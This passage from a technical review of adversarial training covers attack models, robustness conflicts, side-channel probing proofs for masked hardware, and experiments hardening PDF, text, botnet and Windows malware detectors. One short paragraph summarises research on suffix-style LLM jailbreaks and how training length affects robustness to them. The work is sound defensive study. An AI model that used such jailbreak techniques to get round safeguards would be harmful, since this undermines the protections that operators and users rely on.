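for every feature extractor that the training procedure could produce. If such a function exists, then $\rho\,\sigma\,s(V(h,S))$ also bounds the gap, and the defender can shrink it by reducing the source variation, without knowing what the target attack is.

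If we treat the score as the two-feature detector's only internal feature, a source attacker with an L2 limit of 5 can move it up or down by 5, a variation of 10. A target attacker with a limit of 8 can produce a variation of 16. This ratio of 1.6 holds for every linear detector, so $s(v) = 1.6v$ is an expansion function. Dai and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear feature extractors whose weights meet a technical condition, a linear expansion function exists when the source is one Lp ball and the target adds another.

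But there might be no expansion function if the source attacker may change only the first feature, while the target attacker may also change the second. A detector that reads only the second feature has a source variation of 0 and a positive target variation. Since $s(0)$ must be 0, no $s$ can work for it. Dai and colleagues give the extreme case of a source attacker who can't change anything. An attack model that leaves out a whole kind of edit has the same problem, because training against it doesn't show how the detector reacts to that edit.

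To test the idea, they hardened networks with an added penalty that increases with the source variation. A CIFAR-10 network hardened with small L2 changes had a robust accuracy of 0.76% when the attacker could also warp the image. The penalty raised this to 34.40%, but lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 88.49% to 85.21%. On a network hardened with L∞ changes, the penalty raised robust accuracy against all the tested attacks together from 2.48% to 12.59%, but lowered accuracy on unmodified images by almost ten percentage points.

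Dai and colleagues also measured source and target variation in 315 versions of ResNet-18 for each of two source attacks, taken from different training runs and stages of training. In every comparison of L2 and L∞ attacks, a straight line with a modest slope bounded the target variation. This suggests that the approach can work for neural networks, but it doesn't prove that the bound holds for every network that training could produce. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether an expansion function exists for neural networks in general, and that their bounds can be too loose to predict the actual error.

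The theory also does not directly bound robust accuracy. It assumes an error measure that changes gradually, but a tiny movement across the decision boundary can switch an answer between right and wrong.

### Recent work on stronger attacks

More recent research has looked at attackers who use the expected kind of attack but have a larger budget. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) studies jailbreaks that append a string of text to a request. It proves a bound for a simplified language model with linear self-attention, in which the length of the attack is the number of examples in the prompt that the attacker can alter. If the trainer uses attacks of length $M_{\text{train}}$ and the real attacker uses length $M_{\text{test}}$, the bound on the error depends on

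$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

If the attacker goes from 100 altered examples to 400, the square root only doubles, so doubling the training length keeps their ratio the same. Training against short attacks also takes less memory and time, so the result would be useful if it holds for full-size models. It applies to longer versions of the same attack, and it gives no reason to expect protection from a jailbreak that works differently, such as a persuasive story.

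*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) presents TCN, a single network that takes the expected attack strength as a setting, for defenders who don't know how strong an attack will be. On CIFAR-10, TCN with the wrong setting did better in every comparison than an ordinary network hardened at that same wrong strength. A wrong guess about strength therefore does less harm with TCN, but the defender still has to guess the kind of attack.

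### When two kinds of robustness conflict

Hardening a model against one kind of change can also make it more vulnerable to another. Tramèr and Boneh prove that in some cases no classifier can avoid this.

The example has two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature, $x_0$, usually equals the class. There are also $d$ weak features, each a random number with a slightly positive average for class +1 and a slightly negative average for class −1. If there are 10,000 weak features with averages of $\pm 0.02$ and a standard deviation of 1, each is almost useless alone, but a classifier that adds them up is right about 97.7% of the time.

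An L∞ attacker who may change every feature by 0.04 can shift all the weak averages from $+0.02$ to $-0.02$. This moves the sum of the weak features by 400 and defeats a classifier that uses only those features. The same attacker can't flip the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature resists the attack. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can defeat the strong-feature classifier by flipping its feature from $+1$ to $-1$, but can move the sum of the weak features by at most 2, so the weak-feature classifier resists.

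Combining the features doesn't help. After the L∞ attack, an example of class +1 has weak features that look like class −1 and a strong feature that usually points to +1. An example of class −1 looks the same after the L1 attack, because the attacker has flipped its strong feature. The classifier has to give both examples the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. The average error across the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, which Tramèr and Boneh note is no better than always predicting the same class.

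This also shows that an expansion function can exist and still give only a weak bound. For the sum of the weak features, the L1 attacker produces a variation of 4 and the L∞ attacker a variation of 800. An expansion function from the L1 attack to the L∞ attack must therefore multiply the source variation by at least 200.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that a similar conflict exists between robustness to L∞ changes and robustness to small rotations or shifts of an image. They caution that their example is much simpler than real data and doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice. The conflict was weaker in their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, where a network trained to resist several kinds of change usually had an error rate 5 to 10 percentage points higher on each kind than a network trained to resist that kind alone.

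An attacker can also mix different kinds of change. For a linear classifier, mixing two Lp attacks gains nothing, because the effect of a mixture is a weighted average of the two separate effects. But Tramèr and Boneh prove that, in a version of their example, an attacker who combines L∞ noise with a rotation or shift can do more damage than one who must choose between them. Checking each kind of change separately therefore doesn't establish containment for an attacker who can combine them.

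### Proofs for masked cryptographic hardware

Designers of cryptographic chips have proved that security against a simplified side-channel attacker implies security against a more realistic one. Side-channel attacks exploit physical traces of a computation. For example, a smartcard's power consumption depends slightly on the data it processes, so an attacker who records it over many encryptions may be able to work out the secret key.

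In *Private Circuits*, Ishai, Sahai and Wagner replaced this attacker with one who places needles on a chip's wires. In their probing model, the attacker can read the exact values of up to $t$ wires in each clock cycle and learns nothing about the others. They chose this limit partly because equipment with five needles costs much more than equipment with one. The defender also needs to predict only how much information will leak, not how it will leak.

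The defence is masking, which splits every secret bit into random shares. To resist one probe, the construction of Ishai and colleagues uses three shares. The first two are random bits, and the chip sets the third so that all three add up to the secret bit modulo 2. Any two shares look completely random. Computing with the shares without ever combining them is difficult. A NOT gate only has to flip one share, but an AND gate has to multiply the shares of two different bits. It hides the intermediate results by adding fresh random bits to them. To resist $t$ probes, a circuit with $n$ gates grows to a size proportional to $nt^2$.

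Ishai and colleagues prove security by simulation. They show that for every attacker with $t$ probes, a program without access to the inside of the chip could produce readings with the same distribution as the attacker's, so the probes give the attacker nothing useful.

A real power measurement doesn't fit this model, because it contains a little information about every wire at once. *Unifying Leakage Models* (Duc, Dziembowski and Faust) connects the two. Suppose a power reading is high 55% of the time if a bit is 1 and 45% of the time if it is 0. A simulator can produce the same readings while rarely looking at the bit. In 90% of cases it picks "high" or "low" with equal probability, and in the other 10% it looks at the bit and reports "high" for 1 and "low" for 0. The reading is then high $45\% + 10\% = 55\%$ of the time for a 1 and 45% of the time for a 0. The noisy measurement is therefore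 no more useful to the attacker than seeing the bit one time in ten.

If the secret has three shares and the attacker sees each with 10% probability, the chance of seeing all three is one in a thousand. During a computation each share appears on several wires, so the probability has to be lower, but the same principle applies. With enough noise, the attacker is very unlikely to see more than the probing model allows. The real attacker measures many more than $t$ wires, but the information they gain is almost always contained in what the simplified attacker could learn.

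The proof requires a lot of noise. Faust and colleagues use a noise parameter that is 0 when a measurement reveals nothing and 1 when it reveals everything. For $n$ shares that can each take $|F|$ values, they require this parameter to be below $1/(n|F|)$, which is 1/2,560 for ten one-byte shares. They also assume that the noise on different wires is independent, and list removing this assumption as an open problem.

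A defence can fall outside the guarantee and still work, as with the change $(-10,+6)$, because security in the probing model is not necessary for security against noisy measurements. *Masking* schemes regularly have to refresh their shares with new random bits, and one simple method of doing this can be attacked in the probing model. *Simple Refreshing in the Noisy Leakage Model* proves that the same method is secure against noisy leakage.

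In *Formal Security Proofs via Doeblin Coefficients*, Béguinot, Cheng and colleagues found flaws in several published proofs about noisy leakage, although the results may still be true. They also corrected minor errors in the proof that links noisy leakage to the probing model, which considerably improved the resulting bounds.

### Glitches and the repaired model

A more serious problem with the probing model was its implicit assumption that each wire changes its voltage at most once per clock cycle, as Mangard, Popp and Gammel (2005) pointed out in *Side-Channel Leakage of Masked CMOS Gates*. In ordinary chips, the inputs of a gate arrive at slightly different times. The gate reacts to the first input, then changes its output again when the next one arrives, and passes the temporary wrong values on to other gates. These extra changes, called glitches, account for a significant part of a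 chip's power consumption.

Mangard and colleagues analysed a masked AND gate with five input signals. Each signal can stay at 0, stay at 1, rise or fall, which gives $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. Without glitches, the gate's average energy use is the same whether the secret result is 0 or 1, so power consumption doesn't reveal the result. Glitches make the averages differ, so an attacker can recover the secret by averaging enough measurements. Mangard and colleagues confirmed this in circuit simulations of two published gate designs. Mangard and Schramm later examined three attacks on masked hardware for AES, a widely used encryption standard, and concluded that glitches were the biggest threat in practice.

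The mathematics of the probing model was correct, but the model falsely assumed that a probe returns one settled bit. On a real chip, a wire's temporary values can depend on several shares, so measuring that wire may reveal a combination of shares that the model treats as separate. Increasing $t$, the number of probes allowed, would not have corrected this assumption.

Faust, Grosso and colleagues repaired the model in *Composable Masking Schemes in the Presence of Physical Defaults* (2017) by giving the simplified attacker more information per probe. In their robust probing model, a probe on the output of a block of logic gates also reveals all the block's inputs, which covers anything a glitch could expose. A designer can limit what each probe reveals by storing intermediate results in memory cells between clock cycles, because temporary values don't pass through the cells.

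The repair made proofs harder to obtain. Engineers had already designed several masking schemes to withstand glitches, including the one in *An Efficient Side-Channel Protected AES Implementation with Arbitrary Protection Order* (Gross, Mangard and Korak, 2016), which was adapted from Ishai and colleagues' construction. But according to *Glitch-Resistant Masking Revisited*, these schemes had no formal proofs for an arbitrary number of probes. Until then, the only scheme proved both secure in the robust model and safe to combine into larger circuits was a version of Ishai and colleagues' original construction that spreads the computation over two clock cycles.

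## Controlled test in one domain: malicious PDF files

Cryptographers have proved for masked chips that resisting the simplified attacker is enough to resist a real one. Nobody has proved this for PDF malware, so the connection has to be established by experiment. Tong and colleagues ran such an experiment, first published as *A Framework for Validating Models of Evasion Attacks on Machine Learning* (2017), and extended it in 2019 to more detectors and more attacks.

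Tong and colleagues judge an attack model by the defence it produces, because people model attacks to build better defences. They reject the obvious test of comparing the simplified attack with what real attackers can do, which every feature-space attack would fail.

### The design of the test

Hardening follows the same loop whichever attack supplies the examples:

1. Train the detector on ordinary malicious and benign files.
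2. Run the attack on malicious training files and record the feature list of each result.
3. Add these lists to the training data with the label "malicious", remove duplicates, and retrain.
4. Repeat until the attack finds nothing new or a fixed number of rounds is over.

Tong and colleagues harden one detector with each attack, then run the real attack against both. Write $O$ for the real attack, $\tilde h$ for the detector hardened on the simplified attack, $h^*$ for the one hardened on the real attack, and $u(h;O)$ for the share of test files on which $O$ fails to evade detector $h$. The measure of validity is the gap

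$$u(h^*;O) - u(\tilde h;O)$$

A small gap means the simplified attack was about as useful for training as the real one. If one model represents several real attacks, the relevant gap is the largest one.

The second detector, hardened on the real attack, is a baseline. Suppose a detector hardened on the simplified attack resists 70% of real attacks. If hardening on the real attack also gives 70%, the detector's features are probably the limit, and a better attack model wouldn't help. If it gives 98%, the problem is the simplified attack model. The gap between the two results can mislead on its own, because it is also close to zero when neither kind of hardening works or when the detector already resisted the attack before hardening. The undefended detector's result should therefore appear with the other two.

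### The real attack

The real attack is EvadeML, which Xu, Qi and Evans built to evade PDF malware detectors. It takes a malicious PDF and produces 48 random variants by deleting objects, inserting objects from benign PDFs, or swapping objects for benign ones. It sends each variant to the detector, which returns a score, and to the Cuckoo sandbox, an isolated machine that opens the file and checks for malicious behaviour such as suspicious network activity. EvadeML keeps the most promising variants, mutates them again, and stops after at most 20 generations, or roughly a thousand variants per file. It has access to the detector's scores but not its inner workings.

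Tong and colleagues expected EvadeML to be the strongest attack available, because nearly all the others only add material from benign files, while EvadeML can also delete material. It also runs a new search against each hardened detector, so a detector can't pass by recognising old attacks.

The malicious and benign files come from one public archive, Contagio. From 10,980 malicious PDFs, Xu and colleagues had selected 500 whose malicious behaviour the Cuckoo sandbox recognised reliably. Tong and colleagues used 40 of these as starting points for hardening on EvadeML and another 100 for testing. The results therefore cover only malware that Cuckoo easily recognises, less than 5% of the original collection. Hardening one detector took ten rounds and about six days on two servers.

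### The simplified attack

The simplified attacker starts from the feature list $x_M$ of a malicious file and looks for the list $x$ that minimizes

$$Q(x) = f(x) + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i\,|x_i - x_{M,i}|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the detector's score, which is positive for files it considers malicious. The sum is a penalty for the changes, with a weight $\alpha_i$ for each feature, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty matters. The total penalty has no fixed limit, but every change adds to it. With yes-or-no features, all weights equal to 1 and $\lambda = 0.005$, a change is worth making if it lowers the score by more than 0.005. The attacker doesn't stop once the detector classifies the file as benign, because real attackers, including EvadeML, usually try to look as harmless as they can.

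The attack searches for a good list without needing a PDF file or a sandbox. It picks a feature at random, changes it if that lowers $Q$, and continues until no single change helps. It repeats this from several random starting points because the search can get stuck.

### What happened to four detectors

SL2013 is the path-based detector described earlier. Its successor, Hidost, merges paths that mean the same thing, which reduces the 6,087 features to 961. Its designers hoped this would make it harder to evade. PDFRate uses 135 features that describe the file's content and metadata, such as its size and the number of JavaScript objects. Tong and colleagues tested PDFRate with its original numeric features and in a binarized version with yes-or-no features.

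| Detector | Not hardened | Hardened on the simplified attack | Hardened on EvadeML | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% | 34 points |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% | 28 points |
| PDFRate, original numbers | 2% | 100% | 96% | −4 points |
| PDFRate, binarized | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Each percentage is the share of the 100 test files for which EvadeML failed. With so few files, a difference of a few points could be due to chance, and two of the entries differ by one or two points in the 2017 version. The gaps for SL2013 and Hidost are much too large to be due to chance. For these two detectors, the simplified attack was a poor proxy for EvadeML, although hardening on it was far better than no hardening.

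Hidost's redesign didn't help against EvadeML, which evaded Hidost more often than it evaded SL2013. Xu and colleagues had earlier measured SL2013's robustness to EvadeML at 0%. Tong and colleagues fixed a flaw in how EvadeML extracted features and then measured 16%.

EvadeML inserted material from the same collection of benign PDFs during hardening and during the test, which favours the baseline. The detectors hardened on EvadeML had already seen this material in attacks, and might do worse against an attacker with a different collection. The gaps therefore probably make the simplified attack look somewhat worse than it is.

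### Why the choice of features matters

The same simplified attack failed on two detectors and succeeded on a third, so its validity depends on the features it is combined with and can't be settled for PDF malware in general.

The choice of features matters a lot even without hardening. EvadeML evaded the original version of PDFRate on 98 of 100 files and the binarized version on none. This is probably because inserting benign objects changes many counts and sizes, whereas a yes-or-no feature records only whether the file contains a certain kind of object. If an attacker adds a hundred harmless pages to a file that contains JavaScript, the feature for JavaScript stays the same. A gap of zero for the binarized version doesn't show whether the simplified attack is good training material, because EvadeML already failed on every file before hardening.

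With path features, the simplified attacker can remove the script's trigger, `/OpenAction/JS`, for a penalty of only 0.005, even though this disables the malware. The loop then adds the result to the training data as an example of malware. A feature list with no trace of a script may be identical to an ordinary document's, so the detector becomes more likely to flag ordinary documents and gives less weight to the entries that identify malware. EvadeML never benefits from removing the trigger because the sandbox rejects files that no longer do anything malicious. This explanation is inferred from how the attack works, but it is consistent with what Tong and colleagues found when they prevented the attacker from removing the trigger.

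In the 2017 version, they first tried to make the attacker more realistic by giving the features of SL2013 unequal weights. The penalty for changing a feature was 0.5 if it was more common in malicious files than in benign ones, because the attack might need it, and 0.05 otherwise. The hardened detector resisted EvadeML on only 10% of the files, fewer than with no hardening. It isn't clear that the unequal weights were to blame, since the penalty for every change was also at least ten times that in the model with equal weights and $\lambda = 0.005$, which may have produced much milder attacks. Still, only the experiment showed that the resulting model was worse, because the weights had looked like a sensible way to add realism.

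### Finding the conserved features

Conserved features are the ones malware needs to function, and Tong and colleagues identified them automatically. For each of the 40 malicious files they used in hardening, a program deletes one object at a time, repacks the file and opens it in the sandbox. If the file still shows malicious behaviour, the path to that object isn't conserved. The program then replaces the object at each remaining path with one from a benign PDF. This rules out paths that must exist but whose content doesn't matter. A path counts as conserved for that file only if the malware stops working in both tests.

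Different files need different paths, so the next step combines the 40 results into one set. It drops a path if the files that didn't need it outnumber those that did by at least three to one. For example, a path that 5 files needed is dropped if 15 files didn't need it, but kept if only 14 didn't. Dropping a path also removes any path that depends on it, such as `/OpenAction/JS`, which can't exist in a file without `/OpenAction`.

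For SL2013 this leaves 8 of the 6,087 features:

- `/Names`
- `/Names/JavaScript`
- `/Names/JavaScript/Names`
- `/Names/JavaScript/Names/JS`
- `/OpenAction`
- `/OpenAction/JS`
- `/OpenAction/S`
- `/Pages`

Most of these paths lead to a script or start one. Others, such as `/Pages`, have nothing to do with malware and are conserved only because the PDF breaks without them. Hidost has 7 conserved features, and the binarized PDFRate has 4. The method doesn't work for the original PDFRate, because a count or a size can change a great deal without reaching zero. Tong and colleagues left open the question of conserved features for such numbers.

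### Why statistics don't find them

Tong and colleagues tested whether an ordinary statistical method for picking informative features would find the conserved ones. They used L1 regularization, which penalizes a classifier for the weights it puts on its features, so that it drops most of them. When they increased the penalty until SL2013 had only 8 features left, only 3 of those were conserved. To include all 8 conserved features, they had to relax the penalty until SL2013 kept 510 features. The corresponding numbers were 154 for Hidost and 83 for the binarized PDFRate.

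On ordinary files, the classifier with the 8 statistically chosen features had an AUC above 99%, meaning it gave a random malicious file a higher score than a random benign one more than 99% of the time. But EvadeML evaded it easily. The statistics measure how malware differs from other files when nobody is trying to hide it, and many of those differences exist only because attackers haven't bothered to remove them. For instance, malicious PDFs often lack an author's name, which makes the author field a good clue, but an attacker can simply fill it in.

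A classifier that uses only the 8 conserved features has the opposite problem. EvadeML never evaded it, but it misses 11% of ordinary malware at a threshold where it wrongly flags 4% of benign files. Tong and colleagues also tried a detector with a single feature, the presence of JavaScript. It was also robust to EvadeML, but missed 14% of malware at the same false-alarm rate. Detectors built only on conserved features miss too much malware, so Tong and colleagues use these features to correct the model of the attacker instead.

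### Hardening with frozen features

The correction is one extra condition. If $S$ is the set of conserved features, the simplified attacker solves the same problem as before, but with

$$x_i = x_{M,i} \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

The attacker can still change thousands of other features in combinations that no real file could have, but it can't delete the trigger. Every attacked example now contains the features the malware needs to work, and the detector can learn to recognise them whatever other features are present. If a detector has no conserved features, $S$ is empty and the model is the same as before.

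Tong and colleagues compared the automatic selection with what a human expert would probably pick, which is only those conserved features that mention JavaScript.

| Detector | Nothing frozen | JavaScript features frozen | All conserved features frozen | Hardened on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 62% | 100% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 70% | 53% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, binarized | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

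Freezing all the conserved features shrinks the gap from 34 points to 9 for SL2013 and eliminates it for Hidost. For PDFRate, the benefit is in telling ordinary malware from benign files. The binarized detector had become noticeably worse at this when hardened with nothing frozen, and freezing the features reversed most of the decline.

The column for JavaScript features is harder to interpret. For SL2013, freezing four features worked better than freezing eight, but for Hidost, freezing the same four paths worked worse than freezing none. Tong and colleagues take the Hidost result as showing an advantage of the automatic method over the expert's choice. That's fair, but the SL2013 result favors the expert's choice. Both results fit Friedman's argument that a more realistic assumption need not predict better. For Hidost, an attacker who can remove `/OpenAction` but not `/OpenAction/JS` was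 a worse model than one who can remove both, even though it is closer to reality.

The test is also partly circular. The search for conserved features uses deletion and replacement, as EvadeML does, and both rely on the same sandbox to decide whether a file is still malicious. A model that freezes whatever EvadeML can't remove has an advantage against EvadeML, so other attacks are a more informative test of the corrected model.

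### Five other attacks

In the 2019 version, Tong and colleagues attacked the hardened detectors in five new ways, without training the detectors further. Not every attack applies to every detector.

- Mimicry alters a malicious PDF until its PDFRate features resemble those of a benign file.
- Mimicry+ is a stronger version that Tong and colleagues made themselves.
- MalGAN trains a neural network to add features to a malicious file's list until a detector accepts it.
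- Reverse mimicry starts with a benign PDF and inserts a malicious payload, without any knowledge of the detector.
- The last attack exploits a bug in the software that extracts PDFRate's features. Tong and colleagues designed it to defeat the conserved features.

The original Mimicry attack did little damage. The slides that Tong and colleagues presented with the final paper give figures for two of the others:

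| Attack | Detector | Hardened on EvadeML | Simplified attack, nothing frozen | Simplified attack, conserved features frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry+ | PDFRate, original numbers | 6% | 100% | not applicable |
| Mimicry+ | PDFRate, binarized | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse mimicry | PDFRate, original numbers | 32% | 100% | not applicable |
| Reverse mimicry | PDFRate, binarized | 97% | 98% | 100% |
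| Reverse mimicry | Hidost | 28% | 47% | 97% |

After training on EvadeML, PDFRate with its original numerical features resisted EvadeML on 96% of files but Mimicry+ on only 6%. When trained on the abstract attack instead, it resisted both on 100% of files. A test against EvadeML alone would have made the two detectors look about equally good.

The results against MalGAN are even more extreme. In most cases, the detectors hardened on EvadeML resisted none of MalGAN's attacks, while the detectors hardened with frozen features resisted all of them. But MalGAN outputs feature lists, and nobody built these attacks as PDF files. Tong and colleagues count MalGAN as a realizable attack because it only adds features, which they consider easy to do in a real file. The simplified attacker can also add features, with very little penalty, so training already allowed almost everything MalGAN does. This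 is close to containment, so a detector hardened this way should do well. The failure of the EvadeML-hardened detectors is more interesting, although some of the feature lists might not correspond to any working file.

The attack on the software bug was the only one aimed at the conserved features themselves. A binarized PDFRate that used only its four conserved features resisted none of these attacks, while the full detector, hardened with the same features frozen, resisted 98%. The full detector had evidently learned to use other features as well during hardening, even though the attacker in training was free to change all of them. The detectors hardened with nothing frozen resisted every attack of this kind. The version of PDFRate with its original, non-binarized features resisted 30% after hardening on EvadeML.

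Reverse mimicry exposed a weakness that hardening cannot fix, whichever attack model is used. SL2013 and Hidost use only paths that are common in a large collection of PDFs, so the attack can put its script at an uncommon path that no feature records. If no other features change, the infected file has the same feature values as the harmless original, and the detector must classify both the same way. Tong and colleagues conclude that detectors based on paths may be inherently difficult to harden. Without frozen features, hardening on the simplified attack left Hidost at 47%, the weakest of that method's results in the table.

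The five attacks also overlap. Mimicry+ is a variant of Mimicry, and most of the five work mainly by making malware look like a benign file. They don't include a version of EvadeML with many more generations, which might get past detectors that withstood a thousand variants per file.

### Why abstract training might extend further

Training on impossible files prepares a detector for new attacks better than training on real ones, probably because the impossible files are more varied. EvadeML can only insert objects from the benign PDFs it has, and it stops when it finds a variant that works, so its output covers a narrow range of attacks. The simplified attacker can combine features in any way. Many of the combinations are useless, but together they cover far more of what a different attacker might try.

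The number of examples could also explain part of the difference. The 2017 version describes the restriction to 40 starting files as a modification for EvadeML only, while the general loop attacks all 5,586 malicious training files. If the simplified attack used all of them, the difference may partly reflect starting from 5,586 files instead of 40. A test with equal numbers of examples would separate the two explanations.

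*REPLICANT* (2026) supports the idea that variety matters. It compares two ways of producing attacked examples for malware detectors. One optimizes an attack separately for each file. The other trains a general attack strategy, which tries many different routes during training, and collects the successful examples along the way. Detectors hardened on the second kind of example resisted both attacks, including the one not used to harden them, while detectors hardened on the first kind did not generalize as well. Realistic attacks can also produce varied examples, so one that explored more widely than EvadeML might have done better in Tong and colleagues' test.

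However, training against an abstract attack doesn't reliably protect against realistic ones. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) studies detectors that adapt as malware changes over time. It tests whether hardening them against the gradient attack PGD protects against a realistic attack called MalGuise, and vice versa. Hardening on MalGuise gave no protection against PGD, which matches the result for the detectors hardened on EvadeML. But across thirty PGD-hardened models, from six variants in five time periods, hardening didn't consistently help against MalGuise, and allowing PGD larger changes in training didn't reliably help either. The PGD attack model limits the size of the change, so it is closer to the plain model that failed on SL2013 than to the corrected one. The results still show that training against an abstract attack isn't always better than training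 against a realistic one.

### The cost in false alarms

Hardening can make a detector more likely to flag harmless files. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, overall AUC hardly fell. SL2013 stayed above 99% after hardening on the simplified attack with nothing frozen, and Hidost had about 99.8% with its conserved features frozen. But AUC averages over all thresholds, and most of them produce too many false alarms to be useful in practice. At the strict thresholds that a real scanner needs, the hardened detectors caught less ordinary malware than the originals. Freezing the conserved features reduced this loss but did not eliminate it, and detectors hardened on EvadeML mostly did best at these thresholds.

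*Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (2025), which proposes a competing detector, reports a false positive rate of 4.96% on regular files for Tong and colleagues' method. The method can still have a high AUC, because the false positive rate depends on the threshold and on the files. But a rate of 4.96% would be a serious problem in use. An office that receives 10,000 harmless PDFs a day would get about 500 false alarms, and probably far fewer malicious files.

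*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) puts knowledge of PDFs into the attack model in a different way. It measures changes to the tree of objects in the file and allows the attacker to insert or delete whole branches up to a limit. The training method can verify that no attack within that limit succeeds on a given file, whereas Tong and colleagues can only report that a particular search failed. The paper measured this verified robustness on 3,416 malicious PDFs. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who exceed the limit, although the paper finds that they also have to work harder. According to *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, this method raises the false positive rate by 1.78%.

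## Controlled test across text, botnet traffic and Windows malware

The PDF experiments did not show whether the simplified attack did well because its examples were more varied or because there were more of them. Dyrmishi and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing realistic and unrealistic attacks using the same number of examples from each. They ran the same kind of test as Tong and colleagues on short texts, botnet traffic and Windows programs, with an unrealistic attack that takes little compute as the stand-in for a realistic one.

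The test used seven datasets. Three contain text (film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, offensive tweets, and news articles from AG News), three contain traffic from the botnets Neris, Rbot and Virut, and one contains 17,584 Windows programs. The table gives robust accuracy against the realistic attack.

| Data | Realistic attack | Not hardened | Hardened on an unrealistic attack | Hardened on the realistic attack |
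|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Tweet Offensive | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Neris | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

The unrealistic attacks were DeepWordBug for text and PGD for botnet traffic and Windows malware. Training on these attacks completely protected the botnet detectors from realistic ones, helped somewhat with text, and did almost nothing for the malware detectors.

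The starting points range from 0% to 85%, so the raw percentages are hard to compare. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, divide the gain by the room for improvement. If $R_v$ is the robust accuracy of the original model and $R_h$ that of the hardened one, the relative gain is

$$R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{R_h - R_v}{100 - R_v} \times 100$$

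By this measure, hardening with PGD closed 2.4% of the gap for Windows malware, and hardening with AIMED closed 80%. On Rotten Tomatoes, hardening with DeepWordBug closed 4% of the gap. Hardening with TextFooler, the realistic attack, closed only 13%, so text classifiers remained easy to fool even then.

### Text: partial protection

TextFooler might change "poorly executed comedy" to "faintly executed comedy", while DeepWordBug produces "pKorly executed comedy". A spelling and grammar checker caught 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.31% of TextFooler's.

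Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested the hardened models against PWWS, the other synonym attack. Hardening on TextFooler protected against PWWS too, but the two attacks are so alike that this is a fairly easy test of extensibility. Across the three datasets and two realistic attacks, hardening on DeepWordBug gave 12% to 56% of the improvement from hardening on TextFooler. The smallest gain, 1.22 points on AG News, could be due to chance, since the test used only 1,000 articles.

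Increasing the number of unrealistic examples didn't help. Dyrmishi and colleagues extended training from 5 passes through the data to 20, which gave the model about four times as many DeepWordBug examples, but it never became as robust as the model hardened on TextFooler for 5 passes.

They suggest that DeepWordBug's examples cover too small a region. To measure this, they added up the distances from the model's internal representation of each attacked sentence to the centre of all these representations. For positive film reviews, TextFooler's total was 71.7% higher than DeepWordBug's. But the total also grows with the number of sentences, so if TextFooler succeeded more often, part of the difference comes from that. An average distance would be easier to interpret.

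### Botnet traffic: complete protection

No PGD examples satisfied the known rules for valid traffic, while all FENCE examples did. Hardening on PGD nevertheless stopped every FENCE attack on all three botnets. The paper's text still gives slightly lower figures in some places, such as 99.70%, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

A detector that flagged all traffic as malicious would also have a robust accuracy of 100%, so it matters how well the hardened detectors handle ordinary traffic. For Neris, AUC was 97.3% after hardening on PGD, almost the same as before. For Rbot, it was 63.5% both before and after. Random guessing would give 50%, so perfect robust accuracy means little for the Rbot detector. Dyrmishi and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the threshold at which they measured robust accuracy, so even the Neris detector may flag more normal traffic than it did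 before hardening.

For Virut, the unrealistic attack, PGD, was arguably better for training. Hardening on PGD lowered AUC from 80.0% to 78.8%, while hardening on the realistic attack, FENCE, lowered it to 71.9%.

### Windows malware: almost no protection

The malware detector is a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked 1,500 malicious programs with each method and retrained the forest on the resulting examples. Retraining on the PGD examples improved robust accuracy by 0.58 points, or about six files out of roughly 1,070, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Increasing the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference.

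They also ran two versions of the genetic attack MoEvA2. One had to follow known rules about the features, and the other did not. For instance, a program's total number of imported functions can't be smaller than the number of individual imports on its list. All the examples from the first version satisfied the rules, compared with 2% from the second, but the detectors retrained on them had almost the same robust accuracy, 75.75% and 75.35%. This is the study's cleanest test of realism, because the two attacks differ only in their constraints. It suggests that adding known rules to an attack does not by itself make its examples better for training.

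### Measuring direction and aggressiveness

To explain why the domains differed, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the attacks with two measures. The first is cosine similarity, which measures whether two changes point the same way. For an unrealistic change $\delta_U$ and a realistic change $\delta_R$ to the same example, it is

$$\cos(\delta_U,\delta_R) = \frac{\delta_U \cdot \delta_R}{\|\delta_U\|_2\,\|\delta_R\|_2}$$

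The cosine similarity of two changes is 1 if they have the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. The changes $(-3,-4)$ and $(-6,-3)$ from the two-feature detector have a cosine similarity of 0.89, and training on one helped against the other.

The second measure is aggressiveness, which compares the distance an attack moves an example with the distance to the target class. If $\hat{x}$ is the attacked version of $x$, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest original example that the model correctly assigns to the target class, then

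$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x,\hat{x})}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

where $D$ is the straight-line distance. Suppose the nearest benign program is at a distance of 50 from a malicious one. An attack that moves the malicious program by 5 has an aggressiveness of 0.1.

| Data | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness of the unrealistic attack | Aggressiveness of the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
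| Tweet Offensive | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
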